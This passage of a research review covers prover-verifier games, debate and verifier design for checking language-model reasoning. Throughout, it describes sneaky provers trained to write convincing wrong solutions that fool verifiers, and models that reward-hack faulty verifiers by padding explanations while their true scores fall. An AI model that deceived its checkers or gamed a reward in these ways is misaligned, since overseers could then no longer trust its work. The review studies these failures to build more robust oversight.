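Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, a prover with no assigned role whose whole reward was the verifier's score. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data.

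The same prover writes every solution from the same prompt, so the verifier can't use the prover's role to tell whether a solution is correct. The method worked in several respects. The prover generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds, and verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most. At 0.3%, the verifier also became better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set.

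But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with provers trained to be wrong, robustness had increased in only some cases. A likely reason is that a prover rewarded only for the verifier's score stops producing flaws too early. Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution a score of 2 and a subtly wrong one 1.8. This prover will settle on the correct solution, so the verifier won't be trained on the wrong one. A sneaky prover would write the wrong one every time, and the verifier could then learn to reject it.

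In the flawed pilot study, people became no better at judging this prover's solutions. But the study used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, and verifiers of that size gained little from this method and got worse in some rounds. The study was therefore a poor test of whether the method could help people if the verifier were somewhat larger.

A variant of *SPC* shows what can happen to the flaws when the reward doesn't depend on whether they are real. Normally, SPC's sneaky prover trains on three kinds of altered step: those that damage the solver's reasoning and fool the critic, those that damage it but get caught, and those that do no damage. For the variant, Chen and colleagues removed the third kind from the training data.

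| Sneaky prover | Edits that damaged the solver's reasoning | Damaging edits that fooled the original critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| After one round | 25.4% | 32.5% |
| After one round without the harmless edits | 12.1% | 19.6% |

Without examples of harmless edits to avoid, the sneaky prover produced fewer real flaws than it had before the game, and those flaws were no more convincing. A sneaky prover therefore needs pressure in both directions, and the Correctness-Gated reward shows that the balance between them matters too.

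### Choosing the size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated their main experiment, in which the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, with verifiers of other sizes.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Training followed much the same course at every size |
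| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust |

With the smallest verifier, the text had already degenerated in round 0. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45, opens with repeated offers to define "useful concepts" and "useful notations". It then gives ages in dollars, calculates 3 × 5 as 190, and answers 385. The verifier apparently responded to text that sounded like an explanation because it could not follow the arithmetic.

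Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to judge solutions at all, and that adversarial training cannot help them. They suggest that when the verifier is the same size as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two models are so similar. Neither explanation has been tested directly. They also accept that poor settings could explain the failures at both extremes.

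The best ratio probably varies between pairs of models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee, first tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters against translators with 7 billion. The solutions became only slightly more readable, so Kim and Lee switched to a verifier with 1.5 billion. Parameter counts don't convert directly into compute, but even the smaller verifier was one fourteenth the size of the translators, far above one thousandth. The verifier's ability to do the arithmetic probably matters more than how much larger the prover is.

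In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) came to prefer a large critic. The project trains a generator to write reasoning that could lead to a given answer, in the style of Qwen models. A critic learns to tell this reasoning from reasoning that a Qwen model produced. Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. This critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It did well on unseen pairs, but the generator learned nothing from it.

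To address the collapse, Wang used a critic at least as large as the generator. Wang also stopped the critic's initial training once it rated real reasoning at least 0.2 more likely to be genuine than generated reasoning, to keep it from becoming overconfident. Over five rounds of the game, the average authenticity score that a separate model gave the generated reasoning rose from 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real reasoning.

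This does not contradict OpenAI's success with a small verifier, because the critic in *TraceForge* never judges whether reasoning is correct. Its whole job is to separate real from generated text, which is close to what OpenAI's discriminator did. For a verifier, recognizing the author is a distraction. In both projects a small model quickly picked up surface clues, which made it a poor guide for Wang's generator and put OpenAI's verifier at risk of learning style instead of correctness. Wang describes the failure in a few sentences and reports no experiment that changes only the critic's size, so the failure offers little guidance on how large a verifier should be.

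### One side wins too often

In Self-Play Critic, the first round of play raised the critic's ProcessBench score from 70.8% to 76.8%. Chen and colleagues then had the improved sneaky prover play the improved critic, and mixed the new games with those from the first round. The critic trained on the combined data scored only 72.0%, so the second round undid most of the first round's gain.

The two players had become badly matched. The sneaky prover fooled the new critic in 13.2% of games, compared with 32.5% against the original critic. When Chen and colleagues took the second round's games from the more even match against the original critic, the final critic reached 77.7%.

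When one model wins most of the games, the critic can run short of useful training examples. Chen and colleagues have the critic judge each altered step four times, and use the steps it judged correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Each of these steps gives the critic a good and a bad judgement to compare. If every judgement had a 13.2% chance of being wrong, about 43% of steps would yield such a pair. At 32.5%, about 78% would. Real steps vary in difficulty, so the actual shares would be lower. A version trained without these pairs reached 75.0% after the first round, instead of 76.8%.

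A shortage of examples explains why a critic might stop improving, but not why it would get worse. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, which means learning the particular training examples too closely. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, because the version without pairs also fell in the second round, from 75.0% to 71.6%. For the balanced version, they went back to the original critic and trained it on both rounds of data, but they do not say whether they did the same for the unbalanced one. If they didn't, some of the improvement may have come from restarting with the original critic rather than from a more even contest.

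A sneaky prover's low win rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a prover that faces an excellent verifier will also lose nearly every game. Kim and Lee stopped their reproduction of OpenAI's game in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The verifier may have become robust, or the prover may have been too weak to find the verifier's remaining faults. Training a new attacker from scratch, or testing the verifier on natural errors, can help show which happened. In Self-Play Critic, the natural errors in ProcessBench exposed the problem.

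The same imbalance appears in a game where a model must learn which criticism of its solutions to accept. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a helpful critic points out real errors and a misleading critic tries to talk the model out of correct answers. By the second training loop, the model's success rate against a poorly trained misleading critic had risen from 24.0% to 56.3%. The researchers connect this weak opponent to their finding that a single round of play improved mathematical reasoning little or not at all.

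Another approach adjusts the reward so that a mismatch does less harm. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained one model both to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite them. The hint writer's reward is

reward = (success rate without the hint) − (success rate with the hint)

If the solver succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the hint writer's reward is 0.5, the drop in the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds only once in eight attempts without the hint, the hint can earn at most 0.125, since the problem was already too hard. If the solver succeeds every time with or without the hint, the reward is zero, which leaves the hint writer unchanged. In Self-Play Critic, by contrast, a sneaky prover that loses gets −1 even when its flaw was good. Zhang and colleagues designed their reward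 to avoid what they call "one-sided dominance collapse", in which the adversary receives heavy penalties on questions that the solver finds too easy.

With this method, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 47.8% to 58.0%. The better of two ordinary reinforcement learning methods reached 53.7% on the same training budget. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on fixed sets of hints, one written by the starting model and one by Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets helped, but the gains levelled off at a lower point than with the evolving hints, probably because the solver learned not to be misled by the fixed ones.

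These results support keeping the opponent up to date. They support the reward formula less strongly, because the comparison with fixed hints changes the source of the hints but not the hint writer's reward. The model also learns to solve problems rather than to judge solutions.

### Too few successes to learn from

Sometimes a player loses so often that it has no successful attempts to learn from. In Li and colleagues' game, the solver makes 64 attempts to recover from each corrupted passage, and training makes an attempt more likely if it did better than the others. When all 64 fail, none did better than the rest, so the solver learns nothing from them.

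If the chance of recovery on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *G* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 47% when *p* is 1 in 100, but only about 6% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Even one success doesn't help much, because it may contain irrelevant remarks as well as the step that made the solution work, and the solver can't distinguish the two without other successes to compare.

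Li and colleagues write that the solver almost never recovers at first, but they measured recovery rates of 12% to 15% before training. If every passage had a 12% chance of recovery, all 64 attempts would fail on only about 3 passages in 10,000. The shortage must therefore come from passages that were much harder than average, or from the competition problems used in training.

To counter the collapse, the researchers used the extra training on the model's own short repairs. They gave it a small weight and reduced that to zero towards the end, so the final steps relied on the reward alone. To measure its effect, they also trained some models without repairs and others on repairs by GPT-5.

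| Model | Before training | Reward alone | With GPT-5's repairs | With the model's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2% | 19.6% | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 34.4% | 46.4% | 85.7% |

*Each figure is the share of GSM8K problems solved after GPT-5 corrupted part of the reasoning, including problems the models could not always solve.*

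Reward alone taught the models something, but adding their own repairs raised their scores by a further 51 to 60 points. The difference was similar on MR-GSM8K, where scores were 11% to 29% with reward alone and 44% to 73% with the repairs.

The repairs were not enough by themselves, since models that learned from them still did far worse when the sneaky prover received no training.

A model learned more from its own repairs than from those of GPT-5, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues found that the models assigned lower probability to GPT-5's repairs, and they derive a formula in which the immediate gain from training on a repair is proportional to the probability the model assigns to it. All else being equal, a repair that the model is ten times more likely to write brings ten times the gain.

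The derivation assumes that training on one repair has little effect on the chance of writing others. This is questionable, since the training is meant to make one repair help with many different passages. The ablation is stronger evidence than the formula. Training on GPT-5's repairs also changed the models' internal activity more and reduced their accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test unrelated to the game.

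Li and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small maze. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one starting point, then moved it to a misleading corridor. When trained on reward alone, it wandered for a long time before finding its way back and forgot some of the original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to the known route, it learned faster and remembered the route better.

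The sneaky prover is more exposed to this problem than a verifier that answers only "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier is often right even when it guesses, but the prover has to find a wrong solution that the verifier will accept. This may be why Kim and Lee found training too slow until they gave the sneaky prover the true answer.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several of these failures have similar symptoms, so the table lists the most likely cause of each symptom. Some of the remedies are supported by only one experiment.

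| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A small discriminator can easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones | The provers' styles differ, so the verifier can learn style instead of correctness | Reward convincing text ahead of wrong answers, or alter single steps of correct solutions |
| The sneaky prover becomes wrong quickly and convincing slowly, and later rounds are no harder for it | The reward puts being wrong first | Use a reward such as Signed Relative Convincingness |
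| The prover's score rises as its accuracy falls, and the verifier still fails against other attacks | The reward ignores correctness | Give provers separate roles and check their answers |
| The prover writes repetitive nonsense that scores highly | The verifier is too weak to check the reasoning | Use a more capable verifier |
| An equal-sized verifier does not become harder to fool | The sneaky prover may be able to predict its mistakes | Use a verifier with less compute than the prover |
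| A critic does well on unseen pairs, but the generator learns nothing from it | The critic has learned shortcuts | Use a larger critic and stop its initial training early |
| The sneaky prover rarely wins, and the critic gets worse at judging natural errors | The players are badly matched | Pair the sneaky prover with an earlier critic |
| Nearly all attempts to recover from a flaw fail | There are too few successes to reinforce | Train the model on its own repairs as well |

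## Collapse when the label of correctness is weak or missing

A sneaky prover earns its reward when the verifier accepts a wrong solution. The verifier can't also supply the correctness label, because it would never accept a solution it had labeled wrong. The label has to come from another source, and errors in it affect both the prover and the verifier.

If the label marks a flawed solution as correct, the sneaky prover gets no reward for the flaw and stops writing it, while the verifier learns to accept it. The label can also mark a sound solution as wrong, in which case the sneaky prover can earn reward for sound work and the verifier learns to reject it.

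### Right answers from bad reasoning

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Grading against an answer key would label the 16/64 solution correct, so a helpful prover could earn reward for it and the verifier would train on it as an example of good work.

The fraction comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They sorted 131 faults in the correctly answered solutions of a four-billion-parameter model, trained only on final answers, into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences like the cancelled sixes. In another 21, called "Miracle Steps", the right result appeared after steps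 that did not lead to it.

Memory may explain many of the Miracle Steps, since a model that already knows the answer can attach almost any reasoning to it. When asked for an answer without any working, the model had the correct one among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults.

The verifier that Juneja and colleagues trained can also miss unchecked conditions. In one problem, three positive numbers add up to 3, and the task is to decide whether the sum of *x*/(1 + *x*²) over the three numbers is at most 3/2. The verifier accepted a solution that uses Jensen's inequality, which requires the function's graph to curve downwards over the whole range. This graph curves downwards only up to about *x* = 1.73, and one of the numbers could be 2. The conclusion is still true, because *x*/(1 + *x*²) is never more than 1/2,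 so checking the answer against a key would pass the invalid proof.

Stronger models make such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 correct answers through faulty reasoning, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the team chose problems where this fault was likely.

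Even careful human labels depend on a convention about which errors count. Mang and colleagues count an error even if it cannot affect the answer, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lets annotators ignore minor errors of this kind. A verifier that learned one convention would score lower on a test that used the other.

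Mang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a model that scores the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. With the rubric reward, at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly argued for 62.6% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 26.7% with a reward for final answers. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. However, the rubric model is a learned judge, so a sneaky prover could look for its mistakes too.

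### A solver or a rule as the judge

*SPC* labels a step as wrong only if the step makes a solver fail, so it misses any error that the solver repairs. If a step gives 7 × 8 as 54, a capable solver may notice and continue with 56.

The test therefore misses more errors as solvers get better at recovering. Li and colleagues trained models that recovered from 96–99% of inserted flaws on problems they could reliably solve. If one of those models were the judge, hardly any false steps on such problems would count as wrong, so the sneaky prover would have almost nothing to learn from.

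Removing the solver's verdict from the reward, so that harmless edits no longer count as losses, is worse. With this change, only about 2.4% of the sneaky prover's edits both damaged the solver's reasoning and fooled the original critic, compared with 8.3% after a normal round and 4.4% before the game. Against the improved critic, its damaging edits won 8.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the normal version.

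Part of this fall is expected, since the prover made fewer damaging edits once it was no longer trained to make them. Some edits that failed the test may also have contained errors that the solver repaired. The lower win rate is more surprising, because this prover was still learning to fool the critic.

The rule-based oracle that Juneja and colleagues use is more likely to make the opposite mistake, marking a true step as wrong because it differs from the reference step. The sneaky prover gets a reward of 1 for a step that the oracle marks wrong and the verifier accepts, and 0 if the verifier rejects it. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of true steps and 20% of false ones. A false step then earns 0.2 on average, while a true step that the oracle mislabels earns 0.9. The prover does best by rewording true steps so that the oracle mislabels them, and the verifier loses a point whenever it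 correctly accepts one. A better verifier strengthens this incentive because it accepts more true steps and fewer false ones.

This failure cannot have gone far in the experiment, because the trained verifier matched human labels better than the verifiers it was compared with. But a run with a weaker oracle could fail this way while the sneaky prover's reward kept rising.

### Training against faulty verifiers

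Researchers usually can't measure how wrong a label is, because they have nothing better to compare it with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could. A model has to cite the features, such as the user's role or the tool requested, that explain why a software gate allowed or blocked an action. The gate considers ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

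The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those three features gets a score of 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55. A verifier that only checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give both explanations the top score.

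Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model against the exact verifier and seven degraded ones, using the exact verifier to score every output. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | It lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
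| Language-model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | It can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Decision only | It ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant features cost nothing | 0.692 |
| Random noise | It misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | Irrelevant features cost nothing | 0.667, 0.639 |

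*Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.*

The model trained with the sufficiency verifier learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score on new gates reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so the training would have looked successful to anyone watching only the reward.

The decision-only verifier, which works like an answer key, caused a different failure. The model soon got every decision right, so all its attempts earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

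The researchers could largely predict these outcomes before training by giving each verifier pairs of explanations and measuring how often it ranked the worse one higher. The decision-only verifier did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier 20.8%. The verifiers with coarse categories or a missing rule often gave wrong scores, but they ranked the worse explanation higher at most 4.8% of the time, and training against them did little or no harm.

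For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations also did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, although the uncertainty is wide (1.7 to 7.3). The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs with other software, models and settings, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

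The experiment has no sneaky prover, which would probably exploit the opposite kind of error in the judge. A model rewarded for correct solutions can exploit a judge that accepts wrong ones, whereas a sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions and can exploit a judge that rejects correct ones, as in the example of the reworded steps. Before training, it would be sensible to give the judge many correct solutions in unusual wording and count how many it marks wrong.

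### Flawed arguments and unpopular conclusions

Most arguments in prose have no answer key. In philosophy, experts may still disagree about a conclusion after centuries of debate. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) propose judging the argument rather than its conclusion, which they consider easier and less subjective. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness fails against a version of the theory explicitly limited to finite cases.

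The label for a sneaky prover has to reflect the quality of the argument rather than the popularity of its conclusion. For example, "Torture is wrong because most people think so" is a poor argument for a conclusion that nearly everyone accepts. If the label depended on the conclusion, the sneaky prover could earn its reward by arguing well for unpopular views, and the verifier would learn to reject those views however good the argument.

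A decision-theory test described by Epoch AI, a research group, separates 407 questions with correct answers from 130 about attitudes. The attitude questions include Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. People still disagree about whether to take one box or both, but miscalculating the payoff is an error on either view.

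Four sources could supply the label, each with its own assumption.

| Source of the label | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A flaw planted in an accepted argument | The argument was sound and the edit broke it |
| Formal logic | Translating the argument into logic keeps everything that matters |
| Experts | They agree well enough and have time to judge enough arguments |
| Debate between models | Flaws are easier to expose than to hide |

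### Planted fallacies and formal logic

A planted fallacy is useful only if the verifier also sees sound arguments of the same form. For example, it is reasonable to quote a climatologist on the climate, but quoting a talk-show host is a fallacious appeal to authority, even though both arguments rest on somebody's opinion. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) found only 3 such sound counterparts among 183 supposedly valid examples from four datasets. A detector could therefore do well on these datasets by recognizing the form alone.

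To test this, they had a language model write valid arguments in the same form as known fallacies. One detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of one dataset's own valid examples, but 58.9% of these new arguments. As a control, they produced arguments on the same topics in a different form. The detector labelled 85.9% of the controls as the fallacy that matched their new form, and only 0.4% as the original fallacy. Three general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the datasets showed the same pattern.

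The 58.9% may partly reflect how the arguments were written, since the detector flagged 93.5% of the controls, and not all of those were valid. But the wording can't explain why the detector's labels followed the arguments' form so closely. A verifier trained on planted fallacies but no sound counterparts could likewise learn to flag every appeal to an expert.

Other work has improved fallacy detection without a sneaky prover. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, prompted models to consider counterarguments, explanations and the arguer's goal. They report gains of up to 0.60 in F1 without training and up to 0.45 with it. Some of that improvement could come from the models getting better at recognizing the forms of fallacies. No published experiment appears to have trained a fallacy writer and a fallacy detector against each other.

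Formal logic can provide exact labels, as in the planted logic errors that Chi and Wang checked with a theorem prover. But an argument can be logically valid and still fail. Cooper and colleagues give an example that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

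The conclusion follows, so a logic checker would pass the argument. But the second premise isn't purely factual, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

Three experts gave scores of 0.95 to 1, out of 1, to a critique that explains this. Another critique faults the first premise for containing the word "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. The experts gave this critique 0 to 0.05, while the language model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. It reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, just as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer by an invalid step. A sneaky prover for philosophy would have to write text like this, and a label based on the verdict alone would mark it correct.

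### What experts can supply

Expert ratings come closest to measuring the quality of an argument, but they are slow and imperfect. Cooper and colleagues report that rating even a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques. Raters discuss large disagreements and revise their scores. The dataset's creators estimate that even an excellent judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' average, based on about 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

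Reinforcement learning needs far more labels than this. At ten minutes each, 100,000 judgements would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Experts could train a model to judge in their place, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a model on such ratings as a step towards using it for reward. The label would then come from a learned model, as the verifier's score already does. The sneaky prover could get reward for any sound argument that the judge underrates and the verifier accepts.

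Such a judge might also learn to score well on the experts' data by recognizing who wrote each critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The same shortcut can ruin a verifier when two provers write in different styles.

### Debate between trained models

Debate would reduce the need for expert labels by having models expose each other's mistakes. In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim it thinks the estimator has most misjudged, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough to check. This is meant to stop a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that is too hard to examine. The guarantees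 require a well-calibrated estimator, one whose 70% ratings go to claims that are true about 70% of the time, and they require that small errors in its probabilities do not overturn the main claim.

In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters filled both roles, and the task was to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages. The questions had an answer key, but the smaller claims did not, so larger language models judged those claims by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared gap between its probabilities and these verdicts, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

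Neither player clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated throughout training. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had the passage. The prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, so checking them revealed little about the original answer. The judges' verdicts were also noisy, which weakened the training signal for both players.

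Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to this kind of training and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. In the main run, they updated the prover only every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 times. It hardly moved from its starting model, so it is also unlikely that the prover learned to exploit the estimator, which is what they suggest in their abstract. They acknowledge that small models, limited computing power and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure.

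They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment does not show whether debate can expose a capable sneaky prover. Guan and Hou propose starting with claims that a program can check, then training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed claims before training it against a prover that is also learning. In philosophical arguments, a program may be unable to check even the simplest claims.
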